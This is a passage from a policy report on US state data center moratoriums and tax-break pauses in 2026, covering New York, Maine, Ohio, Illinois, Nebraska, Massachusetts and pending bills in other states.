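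Around the time the legislature passed its bill in June, Hochul was saying that municipalities should decide the matter, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Six weeks later, in a year when she was running for re-election, she issued her own statewide pause. Her staff told Axios that an order was the quickest way to act while she continued to negotiate with legislators, and Foley & Lardner reported that an administration staffer also called the legislature's bill complicated. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other Democratic governors might copy the approach. Lawyers compared the order with her treatment of New York City's congestion pricing in 2024, when she used executive action to change a policy that the legislature had passed.

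### The legislature's broader bill

The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Like the order, it halts approvals from DEC and leaves local permits alone, so it is not a blanket ban either. The text published by the New York State Senate differs from the order in most other respects:

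| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered by the halt | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| State approvals halted | Discretionary DEC permits | Any DEC permit, license, registration or other approval |
| Length of the halt | Until the final impact statement | One year from the day the act becomes law |
| Projects that escape it | Application complete before July 14, 2026 | Construction begun by the day the act becomes law |
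| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, education, medical care, certain research | Research at sites that public research institutions control |
| Money for host communities | Voluntary guidance | Required of new large sites and major expansions |
| Utility costs | Proposal due in February 2027 | Separate rates for large data centers by June 2030 |

The lower threshold would not affect the Massena, Tonawanda or Albany projects, which are all far above 50 MW. It matters more for mid-sized projects and for any company that might design a 49 MW data center to avoid the pause. Foley & Lardner warned developers with projects just under 50 MW that a compromise between Hochul and the legislature could still include them.

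The two measures also treat projects already in progress differently. The order allows a company with a complete application to continue even if it has not started building, but the act would stop it. A company that has broken ground but still lacks a state permit could continue under the act, but the order stops it. Because the act exempts construction that begins before it becomes law, a delay in signing it gives more projects time to qualify for the exemption.

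Either the order or the act's halt could end first, depending on when the review is finished and when Hochul signs the act. If she had signed it in early December 2026, the halt would have run until December 2027, about five months after she estimated the order would end. The halt would also have ended before the act's environmental study was due, since DEC would have had until mid-2028 to finish it.

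Much of the act would remain in force after the halt. A company could not get a state permit for a large data center until at least three months after a public hearing in the community where it planned to build. The company would have to pay for the hearing and tell residents beforehand how much energy and water it expected to use and what tax breaks it was seeking.

The act would go well beyond asking regulators for a proposal on electricity by requiring each utility to put large data centers in their own rate class and charge that class the full cost of serving it, including grid upgrades. Those data centers would also have to cover any increase in the price of power caused by data center demand. The commission could not approve any other change in a utility's rates until the utility had proposed such a class. These rules would be hard to carry out because regulators would have to work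 out how much of any price increase was due to data centers. The act gives them until June 2030.

Some of the duties would apply to much smaller sites. Starting in 2030, any data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Builders of new sites at or above that size would have to take on apprentices, use American iron and steel, and either pay prevailing wages or use a union labor agreement. The state would also set energy efficiency goals for data centers of any size, including goals for reusing waste heat, and existing data centers would have two years to comply.

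Supporters of the act say that Hochul's order is too narrow. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the act in the Senate, made that case in August, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported that about 200 people then rallied for the act in Lansing, near Ithaca. The order does leave out many of the act's lasting requirements, and a future governor could withdraw it without the legislature's approval. However, the order has been in force since July, while the act has not yet stopped any permits.

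Rockland County Business Journal predicted in July that Hochul would probably veto the act now that she had her own order. By early December she had neither signed nor vetoed it. A New York governor's time to decide begins only when the legislature sends over the bill, and it had not done so by December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at another rally, which Dalban covered.

### The response from business and the planned tax repeal

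Before Hochul announced her moratorium, the central New York economic development group CenterState CEO argued against one in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*. It called for clear and enforceable conditions instead, and pointed to the state's "Green Chips" program as a model. That program sets environmental and community investment standards for companies. Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters on the community investment guidance, and Amazon, Meta and Google did not immediately respond.

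It is unclear how much construction the order has stopped. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reported a figure of $10 billion on the day of the signing. That figure cannot include every large proposal in the state, since Stream US Data Centers plans to spend $19 billion on a site in the town of Alabama, in western New York.

Stream's project also shows how much the sales tax exemptions that Hochul plans to repeal can be worth. The company is seeking $1.43 billion in sales tax relief, about 7.5% of the project's cost. Half would come from state revenue and half from local.

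Hochul plans to pursue the repeal, along with legislation on who pays for grid infrastructure, in the 2027 legislative session, which runs from January to June. She won re-election on November 3, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York* (2026). Until a repeal passes, a large data center that the order does not stop can still seek the exemption.

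## Maine's vetoed moratorium and the proposals in other states

On April 14, 2026, three months before Hochul signed her order in New York, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped more than New York's order does, because it applied to local governments as well as state agencies. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, although she agreed that Maine should have a moratorium.

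### What LD 307 would have stopped

The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred municipalities, state agencies and quasi-independent state entities from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers with loads of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. The ban would have covered approvals to operate a data center as well as to build one. It made no exception for projects already in progress, so a developer missing even one permit would have had to wait.

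LD 307's threshold of 20 MW, enough to power about 16,000 homes, would have affected more than the largest projects. The technology company LiquidCool Solutions had arranged for 24 MW of power at the former Loring Air Force Base, on top of the 2 MW already available in its warehouse, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. Under LD 307, the company could probably still have opened a smaller data center there.

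During the halt, a council led by the state's energy commissioner would have studied the industry. Its 13 other members would have come from state agencies, utilities, towns, the Wabanaki tribes, an environmental group and a labor organization. Its work would have included finding ways to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills and considering developers' use of nondisclosure agreements. Its report would have been due on February 1, 2027, nine months before the end of the halt, so the legislature could have acted on it that year.

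The sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, wanted time to write rules before the data center industry arrived. She argued in Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026) that the industry had grown faster than policy in other states. Maine had no large data centers when the bill passed, according to the Maine House Democrats' press release *Legislature sends bill establishing temporary pause on data centers*. But developers had recently announced plans to build in Sanford and Jay.

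### The exemption Mills wanted for Jay

The Androscoggin Mill, a paper mill in Jay, closed in 2023. Its new owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, planned a $550 million data center on the site. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), Mills said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. She argued that it would avoid the harms described in the bill, including higher electricity rates, by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. She wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay.

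The town had good reason to want the project, since the mill made up about 22% of Jay's tax base when it closed, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. A uniform halt blocks data centers even in towns that want them. But an exemption lets one town accept a project that could raise electricity costs for people elsewhere in the state, who have no say in the decision.

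Legislators could have compromised by passing a rival version of the bill, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which would have let the state's Public Utilities Commission exempt individual projects. To qualify, a developer would have needed control of its site before the law took effect and proof that the grid could supply the data center without upgrades at other customers' expense. The commission would also have had to find that the data center would not materially harm local water supplies. The Jay project could have sought an exemption under these rules, which applied to every developer. The legislature instead passed the version without exemptions and also declined to exempt Jay by name.

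The Jay project might not have met that standard. Before the House voted on the veto override, Sachs said her committee had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy, and had not received it. Budion (2026) reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* that Sachs also disputed two of the governor's claims. Mills had written that the project already had several permits, but Sachs found that some were for an earlier project on the site. Mills also said the town had worked on the data center for two years, but Sachs said local officials learned of it only after she introduced her bill.

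Emails later showed that the day after the bill passed, JGT2's Tony McDonald asked the town manager for letters that would "help give the Governor 'cover'" for a veto, and sent a draft. O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* reports that the town's selectmen quickly signed a letter. A spokesman for Mills said that seeking local views was standard practice and that the legislature had never held a public hearing on the moratorium itself. The emails show that the developer organized the letters, but they do not show that the town's support was insincere.

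On April 29, the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the 92 votes needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). The bill had first passed by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, and The Maine Monitor pointed out that neither vote reached two-thirds.

### Jay after the veto

Sentinel Data Centers, which was going to run the Jay data center, pulled out seven weeks after the veto. McDonald had planned to break ground in July, according to NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). In Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026), Sachs said the project's benefits had seemed "overstated at best." McDonald and others partly blamed political resistance to data centers in Maine. Sentinel has not publicly explained its decision. The project might have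 been too weak to succeed anyway, or Sentinel might have left a sound project because another moratorium seemed likely.

Another moratorium now has better prospects. Mills could not run again because of term limits, and all three candidates to succeed her said they would have signed the ban, O'Connor reports. The winner, Democrat Hannah Pingree, said in November that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers, according to Valigra (2026), *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*. A day earlier, JGT2 had applied for new permits to revive the project. It planned an open house on December 10 to answer questions, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*.

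State Senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted LD 307's moratorium to the legislature that took office on December 2. The moratorium could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both chambers supported it (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Jay's new applications would not necessarily protect the project, because the resubmitted language would stop agencies from issuing permits as well as accepting applications. JGT2 would need all its permits before the bill took effect.

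The new bill keeps the old end date of November 1, 2027, so the halt would last ten months at most. It leaves out the study council because Mills created a similar one by executive order after her veto. That council's recommendations are due on January 29, 2027. Sophie Warren, a newly elected state senator, has submitted a separate bill to put the main ones into law. At least eight towns, including Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset, had adopted their own protections by mid-November.

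### How the bills in other states would end a halt

By June 2026, legislators in 14 states, including Maine and New York, had proposed a moratorium. When Mills vetoed Maine's bill, no other state's bill had passed even one chamber, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Nation's First State Data Center Moratorium Vetoed by Maine Governor* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute of Government listed most of the bills as "introduced" on June 8, but at least three of those, in Maryland, New Hampshire and Georgia, had already died.

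The bills differ most in what would end the halt. Georgia's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have barred local governments from issuing permits for data centers of any size until March 1, 2027. It exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026, so in practice the halt would have lasted eight months. Representative Ruwa Romman, who introduced the bill while running for governor, told The Atlanta Voice that officials needed time to put proper regulations in place. The bill describes data centers as "a valuable economic resource" whose effects the state should understand before more are built, but it did not set up a study. A separate bill, HB 1059, would have created a commission to assess those effects.

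Maryland's HB 120 had no end date. It would have blocked any data center that did not already have all its permits until the legislature passed a law requiring every new data center to be built beside a power plant, with enough new generating capacity there to cover it, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026). The moratorium was therefore a way to force a decision on electricity, since companies that wanted to build in Maryland would have had a strong reason to support the power law. But if legislators could not agree on one, the moratorium would have continued indefinitely. South Carolina's H 5526 carries a similar risk, because it would stop local approvals until the legislature adopts a "comprehensive oversight framework."

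New Hampshire's HB 1265 would have banned starting construction on any data center for one year while a committee studied the environmental effects. Unlike the bills that stop officials from issuing permits, it would also have applied to companies that already had permits. A House committee voted 15 to 0 against it, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on March 11, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *prohibiting the construction of data centers in the state* (2026).

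In Virginia, Delegate Irene Shin's HB 1515 would have barred local governments from giving final approval to new data centers until utilities had connected all the data centers already waiting, or until July 2028, whichever came first. The 2028 date could matter a great deal, since new requests might keep the queue from ever emptying. Cardinal News (2026) reported that in February a House subcommittee postponed the bill until the 2027 session.

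In October, Senators Russet Perry and Danica Roem, who represent parts of Loudoun and Prince William counties, filed a tougher Virginia bill, SB 843, which would stop local and state approvals from July 2027 to July 2030. It would also halt power lines and on-site power plants that serve only data centers, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). That could delay some projects that already have building permits. Developers might hurry to get approvals before July 2027 if the bill seemed likely to pass. Legislators are due to debate it and other proposed moratoriums in January 2027.

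| Bill | What it would halt | End of the halt | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine LD 307 | State and local approvals, 20 MW or more | November 1, 2027 | Vetoed April 24, 2026; moratorium resubmitted for 2027 | Butts |
| Georgia HB 1012 | Local permits, any size | March 1, 2027 | No action after January 28, 2026 | BillTrack50 (2026) |
| Georgia HB 1059 | Local permits, any size | December 2028 | Died April 2, 2026 | BillTrack50 |
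| Maryland HB 120 | Approvals and construction, any size | Passage of a law on power supply | Died April 13, 2026 | BillTrack50 |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | Start of construction, any size | One year after taking effect | Rejected March 11, 2026 | New Hampshire General Court |
| Virginia HB 1515 | Local approvals, 1 MW or more | Connection of waiting data centers, or July 2028 | Put off until the 2027 session | Cardinal News |
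| Virginia SB 843 | State and local approvals | July 2030 | Debate due in January 2027 | Williamsburg Yorktown Daily |

### Bill counts and the federal moratorium

Moratoriums are a small part of what legislators have proposed. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 data center bills in the 2026 legislatures, of which 47 had become law or passed as resolutions by the end of July. Sixteen of the 47 imposed new regulations, nine cut back existing incentives, and twelve called for data collection or a study. Only two increased incentives, both dating from April 2025.

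Bernard, who tracks the bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, also found that legislators had become less interested in attracting data centers. About 11% of the 473 bills created or increased incentives, compared with 32% of the 308 bills in his review a year earlier. The earlier review covered several years of legislation, so the change may have been less sudden than it appears.

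State bills rarely mention AI. Some activists oppose data centers near their homes because they object to AI, Bernard notes, but the bills deal with the buildings' practical effects, whatever the computers are used for. This may be partly because states already regulate land, water and utilities, so they can write rules on those subjects and then lift a pause. Vermont's S 205 is an exception, at least in wording, because it would pause "AI data centers" until 2030.

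At least 13 of the 43 data center bills in Congress named AI in their titles. The strictest was the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. It would halt construction nationwide until the country adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. Maryland's halt also depended on later legislation, but only on a single law about electricity. Ending the federal halt would require agreement on some of the most disputed questions about AI.

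That agreement is unlikely to come soon. None of the 47 enacted measures Bernard counted was federal, and only 14 of the 43 bills in Congress proposed new regulations. Republicans in Congress seemed less willing to restrict data centers than Republicans in state legislatures. The exception was making data centers pay their own power and grid costs, an idea the White House had endorsed in a voluntary pledge. The moratorium bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

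### The case against a statewide halt

Developers, technology companies, chambers of commerce, labor unions and electric utilities have all opposed state moratoriums. Their most direct objection is lost investment. Koutroubas (2026), writing for New Hampshire's contractors, called HB 1265 "the most extreme policy option available" because it would stop an entire category of commercial construction. Supporters answer that a halt only delays projects until the state has rules. For some projects, though, a delay may have the same effect as a ban. McDonald told Jay's select board that the moratorium "would kill this project," although he tried again in November after the project lost its operator in June.

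Opponents also warn that companies will build elsewhere. In New York, industry representatives worried that companies would see a moratorium as a sign they were unwelcome, and that this could keep them away even after it ended. A move to another state satisfies people who simply do not want a data center nearby, but it does less for those worried about electricity bills, because states on the same grid share some of the grid's costs.

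A third argument, made by President Trump's administration and many governors, is that the United States needs data centers to compete with China in AI. In the Maine House, Republican Billy Bob Faulkingham argued that "our enemies are not going to stop putting data centers in their countries." This argument fits poorly with the warning that companies will move, because a data center built in New Hampshire instead of Maine adds just as much to the country's computing capacity. It is also weak for a state that had no large data centers. It is stronger in Virginia, which has more than 680 data centers in operation or planned, and strongest against a national halt, which would leave companies nowhere else in the country to build.

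Some opponents say the decision belongs to local officials, who know whether their town wants a data center. In June, St. Lawrence County, in northern New York, passed a resolution affirming local authority over data centers, but also urged its towns to consider their own moratoriums. Local officials can also stop a project. In May, the town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, unanimously approved a six-month moratorium after a developer proposed a 300 MW data center. More than 350 residents attended the meeting.

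But a town has little reason to count costs that fall outside its borders. In the override debate, Sachs argued that a project that might shift costs to ratepayers across Maine should have to meet a high standard of transparency and proof. Mills believed the state's existing environmental permits and its rules on traffic, noise and utility service would prevent harm from the Jay project. But when she created her council, she told the state's energy department to find new ways to protect ratepayers from data center costs, which suggests she did not think the existing rules were enough for the industry as a whole.

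## Governors who stopped granting tax breaks

Between late May and late July 2026, the governors of Ohio, Illinois, Massachusetts and Nebraska stopped granting new tax breaks to data centers but left companies free to build them. None of the four changed the law. They could act alone because a company in their states cannot claim the tax break until a state office approves its application.

### The approval a governor can withhold

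A governor acting alone can do little about an exemption that applies automatically to anyone who meets the conditions in the tax code. In Illinois, however, a company needs a memorandum of understanding with the state and approval from the state's revenue department, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2025 Data Centers Annual Report*. In Nevada, a state board must approve the tax break by a two-thirds vote before a data center can pay a reduced sales tax of 2%, according to the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Nevada Data Center Tax Abatements* (2025). Governor Joe Lombardo curtailed that program in September (Neugeboren, *Lombardo curtails Nevada data center tax break program in executive order*, 2026).

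In Ohio, the Tax Credit Authority votes on each request for a data center tax exemption. Every member is either a Republican appointee or part of Governor Mike DeWine's cabinet, State Senator Kent Smith said in the Ohio Senate's *Smith Responds to DeWine's Pause on Data Center Tax Exemption* (2026). An instruction from DeWine was therefore likely to be enough to pause the exemptions.

This power covers only future approvals, so companies that already have an agreement keep their tax break. Because the statute has not changed, any governor after DeWine, who leaves office in January 2027, can restart the program with another instruction to the same office.

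### DeWine's veto and his pause

Smith, a Democrat, and Louis Blessing, a Republican, had been trying to repeal Ohio's exemption since December 2024, according to the Ohio Senate. The legislature voted to end it in the 2025 budget, but DeWine vetoed the repeal. He cited Ohio's need for high-tech jobs and the billions of dollars in construction work that data centers create, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*.

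House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican like DeWine, wanted to override the veto. He argued that everyone else who puts up a building pays tax "when they go down to the local lumber yard," WYSU (2026) reported in February. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market research group, later defended the exemption to legislators, comparing it to one that manufacturers have long had and arguing that taxing what businesses buy raises prices for their customers. Huffman was talking about building materials and the institute about equipment, which accounts for most of the spending.

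On March 9, 2026, Ohio's construction unions and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) joined Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in a letter asking Huffman not to hold an override vote. They warned that ending the program abruptly would make it harder to finance data centers and find tenants for them, according to WYSO (2026). Matt Szollosi, who leads one of the union groups that signed, testified that thousands of building trades members were working on Ohio data centers in 2025, CityBeat reported.

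The veto still stood in May, when News 5 Cleveland and Signal Ohio reported that the exemption had cost the state nearly 12 times what officials had forecast for 2025. On May 27, DeWine told the chair of the Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests, saying a pause was appropriate while a new legislative committee studied the industry. In his statement, reprinted in BG Independent Media's *DeWine pauses tax exemptions for data new centers*, he mentioned how much the companies had invested but not what the exemption had cost.

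Smith called the pause an admission that the tax break had gotten "out of control." The timing is equally consistent with his explanation and DeWine's, because the committee held its first hearing the same day. Smith also argued that DeWine must have known when he vetoed the repeal that the exemption had cost $554 million in 2024, since his appointees and cabinet sat on the Tax Credit Authority. The board's membership alone doesn't show this, because the board approves the agreements but the Department of Taxation calculates their cost.

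The pause did not stop one application. On June 1, the authority gave the data center company Cologix a ten-year, 50% state sales tax exemption, worth $42.3 million, for two projects near Columbus. State Representative Sean Patrick Brennan, a Democrat who supported the pause, criticized the award in *Rep. Brennan Voices Disappointment Over Additional $42.3M Data Center Tax Break* (Ohio House, 2026).

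Several Republicans thought DeWine had done too little. Representative David Thomas said legislators had learned of the rising cost only from the news, and he called for full repeal. Huffman said the cost made no difference to him because he considered the tax break unnecessary. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce opposed the pause, saying that becoming "less business friendly" was the wrong way to pursue the industry's gains, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Gov. DeWine freezes controversial data center tax break, for now*.

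### Ohio's joint committee and the repeal bill

Signal Ohio's *Ohio lawmakers go deep on data centers* reported that the Joint Data Center Committee, led by two Republicans, began with an hour of testimony from an industry lobbyist. The committee then heard from residents at a sometimes tense hearing, where one co-chair, Senator Brian Chavez, asked a witness whether anyone had paid for his testimony. The other co-chair, Representative Adam Holmes, said that what residents told the committee "resonates," according to WYSU (2026).

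Meanwhile, legislators tried to pass rules before the study was finished. House Bill 646 began as a plan for a study commission, but by June 9 the Senate Energy Committee was considering a substitute that would regulate data centers (Bryden, 2026, *Data center bill falls short*). Supporters hoped to send the bill to DeWine before the summer recess. But a dispute among lawmakers over how large a tax break the state should offer held up the bill (Tomich, 2026, *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers*), and on June 10 the Senate sent it back to committee.

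The next day, the joint committee discussed the agreements that DeWine's pause does not affect. Lydia Mihalik, who directs the Department of Development, suggested the state could try to renegotiate them, but she expected companies to decide according to their own business interests. Representative Chris Glassburn, a Democrat, urged the state to try, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). A company seems unlikely to give up a tax break it already holds unless the state offers something in return.

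Smith and Blessing's current repeal bill, SB 374, would not affect those agreements either. They introduced it on March 11, and it would prohibit only new exemptions, according to LegiList's *Prohibit new data center sales tax exemptions* (2026). At first the bill would do no more than DeWine's pause, but a new governor could not reverse it without the legislature.

The bill did not get its first hearing until November. By then, Ohio voters had approved all 21 local ballot measures to restrict or ban data centers, Donaldson (2026) reported in *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*. Even so, the bill is unlikely to pass, and some Republicans doubt that the state needs the revenue, according to The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026). If it does not pass before the legislative session ends in December, its supporters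 will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

### Illinois and the POWER Act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, used his February budget address to ask the legislature to suspend tax breaks for new data centers for two years from July 1. Legislators adjourned in the spring without agreeing to it. Less than a week later, Pritzker ordered the suspension himself, according to *Future data center tax breaks on hold* (Raju, 2026).

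On June 5, Governor Pritzker ordered the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity to stop processing agreements starting July 1. That gave companies with pending applications almost four weeks to finish, and Croke Fairchild's *Governor Pritzker Directs DCEO to Pause Data Center Investment Program Agreements* (2026) advised clients to contact the department immediately. The state will honor any agreement signed before July 1. Each exemption lasts 20 years, so a company that met the deadline could keep its tax break into the 2040s.

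Pritzker's main concern was electricity bills. He said data centers were asking for "too much for too little in return," according to Bloomberg's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). He also published a framework for legislation, which *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (Miller, 2026) reprinted in full. The framework would put data centers in their own rate class and charge them for the costs they impose on the grid. Data centers that did not supply their own clean energy could lose power when the grid was strained. The framework would also ban nondisclosure agreements with local governments and require new water permits.

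The IBEW, which had signed the Ohio letter in March, objected that "no governor — Democrat or Republican — is a king." The union argued that the legislature had created the program by statute and never repealed it, so Pritzker could not tell an agency to stop running it just because his proposal had failed. The objection has some force in Illinois because legislators had considered a two-year suspension and not passed it. A short pause during negotiations looks like ordinary administration, but the longer it lasts, the more it resembles a repeal the legislature never passed. The union also pointed out that Pritzker had celebrated the program in 2019, calling data centers "as critical a part of our infrastructure as our roads, trains and schools."

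Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, said the pause would do nothing to lower bills and would send jobs to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, which share a grid with Illinois (Fortune, 2026). The group is right that withdrawing a tax break does not change electricity rates. Pritzker's framework relies on the separate rate class to do that, which requires legislation. Ohio was a poor example of a rival because DeWine had stopped granting new exemptions nine days earlier.

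The main bill under negotiation is the POWER Act, which environmental groups introduced through legislative allies in February. It aims to limit data centers' effects on utility bills, water and the climate, according to NRDC's *Pritzker Announces Two Year Suspension of State Tax Incentives*. Pritzker had hoped for a deal in the fall veto session, but talks stalled. As of December 2, legislators were aiming for the lame-duck session instead, according to Dougherty's *Data center inaction* (2026). Environmental groups had begun calling for a moratorium in place of a comprehensive bill. Senator Ram Villivalam, a sponsor of the POWER Act, is also sponsoring a narrower, "skinny" bill.

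### Nebraska's exclusion of one industry

Nebraska Governor Jim Pillen, a Republican, signed Executive Order 26-17 on July 20. It bars approval of data center applications under the ImagiNE Nebraska Act, the state's main business incentive program. Pillen first said the order applied to large data centers, then clarified that it covered all new ones, according to *Pillen rescinds ImagiNE Act tax incentives for new Nebraska data centers* (Bamer, 2026).

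The ImagiNE program is open to many industries. Under it, the state refunds the sales tax a qualifying company has paid, along with the property tax on its equipment. State Senator Mike Jacobson explained in a column that investments above $50 million carry no job requirement. This suits data centers because they need few permanent workers for their size.

Pillen argued that companies investing so heavily did not need the state's help, and said Nebraska should attract "givers, not takers." He also worried about water and electricity. He said data centers use 11.5% of Nebraska's electricity and that their demand had kept other businesses from expanding. Jacobson, who gave Pillen the idea for the order, added that the state had a budget shortfall and that local governments needed the property tax. Pillen said he did not know how much data centers had received under the program, but that it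 was "too much." Neither man estimated the savings.

Lynne Walz, the Democrat running against Pillen, said Pillen had lobbied senators for the same incentives less than four months earlier. Another Democrat, Senator Danielle Conrad, said she had offered an amendment in the spring that would have done much the same thing, and that Jacobson had voted against it. Jacobson replied that the amendment had not had a hearing and might have affected data centers that already had agreements. The amendment also had a different target, since it would have denied incentives to privately owned power plants, and a data center that bought its electricity from a public utility could still have qualified.

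The National Taxpayers Union's *Nebraska Executive Order Against Data Centers Makes State Tax Policy Worse* calls the order "an effective moratorium" because it denies data centers a benefit that other businesses can still get. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair because the program is a general one, but the order does not stop anyone from building. Pillen said at the signing that the order was not a moratorium, yet he wrote in the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Data Center Development & Protecting Nebraska Resources* that it "formalizes the pause I put on data center development."

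Pillen has since appointed 17 people to a task force on data centers' use of water and power (Nebraska Governor's Office, *Gov. Pillen Announces Appointments to the Newly Created Data Center Task Force*). Jacobson plans to introduce a bill in 2027 to put the order into law.

### Massachusetts stops a program in its second month

The Massachusetts legislature created a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2024, but the state took until May 2026 to finish the rules. The rules exempted qualifying companies' equipment, software, electricity and construction from the 6.25% tax for 20 years, according to CommonWealth Beacon. On June 25, Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, told her economic development office to stop accepting applications for new data center projects.

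Healey said the halt would last until residents had strong protections against higher gas and electric bills. Under the accompanying framework, summarized in *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails* (Massachusetts Governor's Office, 2026), developers are expected to pay for the clean energy and grid equipment their projects need. Projects with public incentives are also expected to support good jobs, including through labor agreements with unions.

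Massachusetts union leaders, including an IBEW vice president, praised Healey's framework, although the IBEW had condemned Pritzker's pause three weeks earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that the Illinois program already supported thousands of union construction jobs, while the Massachusetts program was only about a month old. Healey's framework therefore put little existing work at risk, and it offered unions a condition on future tax breaks.

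On September 8, Healey went further with an executive order that requires pending data centers to reach a community benefits agreement with their host town before state permitting can begin, according to GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026). A town could therefore hold up a project by refusing to agree, even though Massachusetts has no moratorium. The order also forbids state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements with data centers. The Recorder reported that Healey did not give a direct answer when asked that month when the state would accept tax break applications again.

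### What would end each pause

None of the governors set an end date. DeWine tied Ohio's pause to the committee's study but did not say what would happen when the study ended. Pritzker and Healey each want new protections before granting tax breaks again. Healey's administration can decide when its protections are strong enough, but much of Pritzker's framework depends on a legislature that has so far failed to agree.

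| State | Pause announced | Applications in progress | What would end the pause | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | May 27, 2026 | One went ahead | Linked to the joint committee's study | Repeal bill had its first hearing in November | BG Independent Media; The Columbus Focal |
| Illinois | June 5, effective July 1 | Had until July 1 to finish | Agreement on a wider framework | POWER Act talks stalled on December 2 | Croke Fairchild; Dougherty |
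| Massachusetts | June 25 | No exception announced | Stronger protections for residents | No restart date given in September | Massachusetts Governor's Office; The Recorder |
| Nebraska | July 20 | No exception announced | No condition announced | Bill to make it law planned for 2027 | Nebraska Governor's Office; Bamer |

All four governors still see a place for data centers in their states. DeWine called them "a critical component" of the modern economy when he announced his pause. Pillen praised the benefits of data centers and AI at his signing, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Pillen ends tax incentives for data center developers building in Nebraska* (2026), and his economic development director said the country had to build them for national security. Healey's framework describes them as a significant economic opportunity. Pritzker was more guarded in June than in 2019, but he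 said Illinois could keep leading in technology if data centers paid their share of the costs.

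## Legislatures that froze, narrowed or repealed tax breaks

A statute can take a tax break away from companies that already have one, which the governors' pauses cannot do. Legislatures in Nebraska, Minnesota, Washington, Arizona and Maine have cut back their data center tax breaks, but none has ended all of them for every data center. In Pennsylvania, both chambers voted in June 2026 to fully repeal the sales tax exemption, but the repeal did not become law.

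### Single exemptions in Nebraska and Minnesota

Nebraska's legislature made the narrowest change, repealing a sales tax exemption for equipment that data centers bought and then sent out of state. The exemption did not cover servers that stayed in Nebraska, so the repeal did not affect the refunds that Governor Jim Pillen closed to new data centers in his July order.

Minnesota ended its exemption for electricity in 2025 but kept the one for equipment, which is worth more to most companies. Suppose a 100 MW data center runs at full load all year and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $70 million a year, and Minnesota's 6.875% sales tax adds $4.8 million. The same tax on $1 billion of servers would be almost $69 million. Even if the company replaces those servers only every five years, the equipment exemption saves it nearly three times as much per year as an electricity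 exemption would.

### Washington's tax on replacement servers

Since July 1, 2026, data center operators in Washington have had to pay sales tax when they replace servers. Governor Bob Ferguson, a Democrat, signed the change, SB 6231, on April 1, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Washington Removes Tax Exemption for Data Center Equipment Replacement* (2026). Plautz's *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (2026) reported that new data centers can still buy their first servers tax-free. Companies can apply for that exemption until 2036 in rural counties and until 2028 in the three urban counties that qualify.

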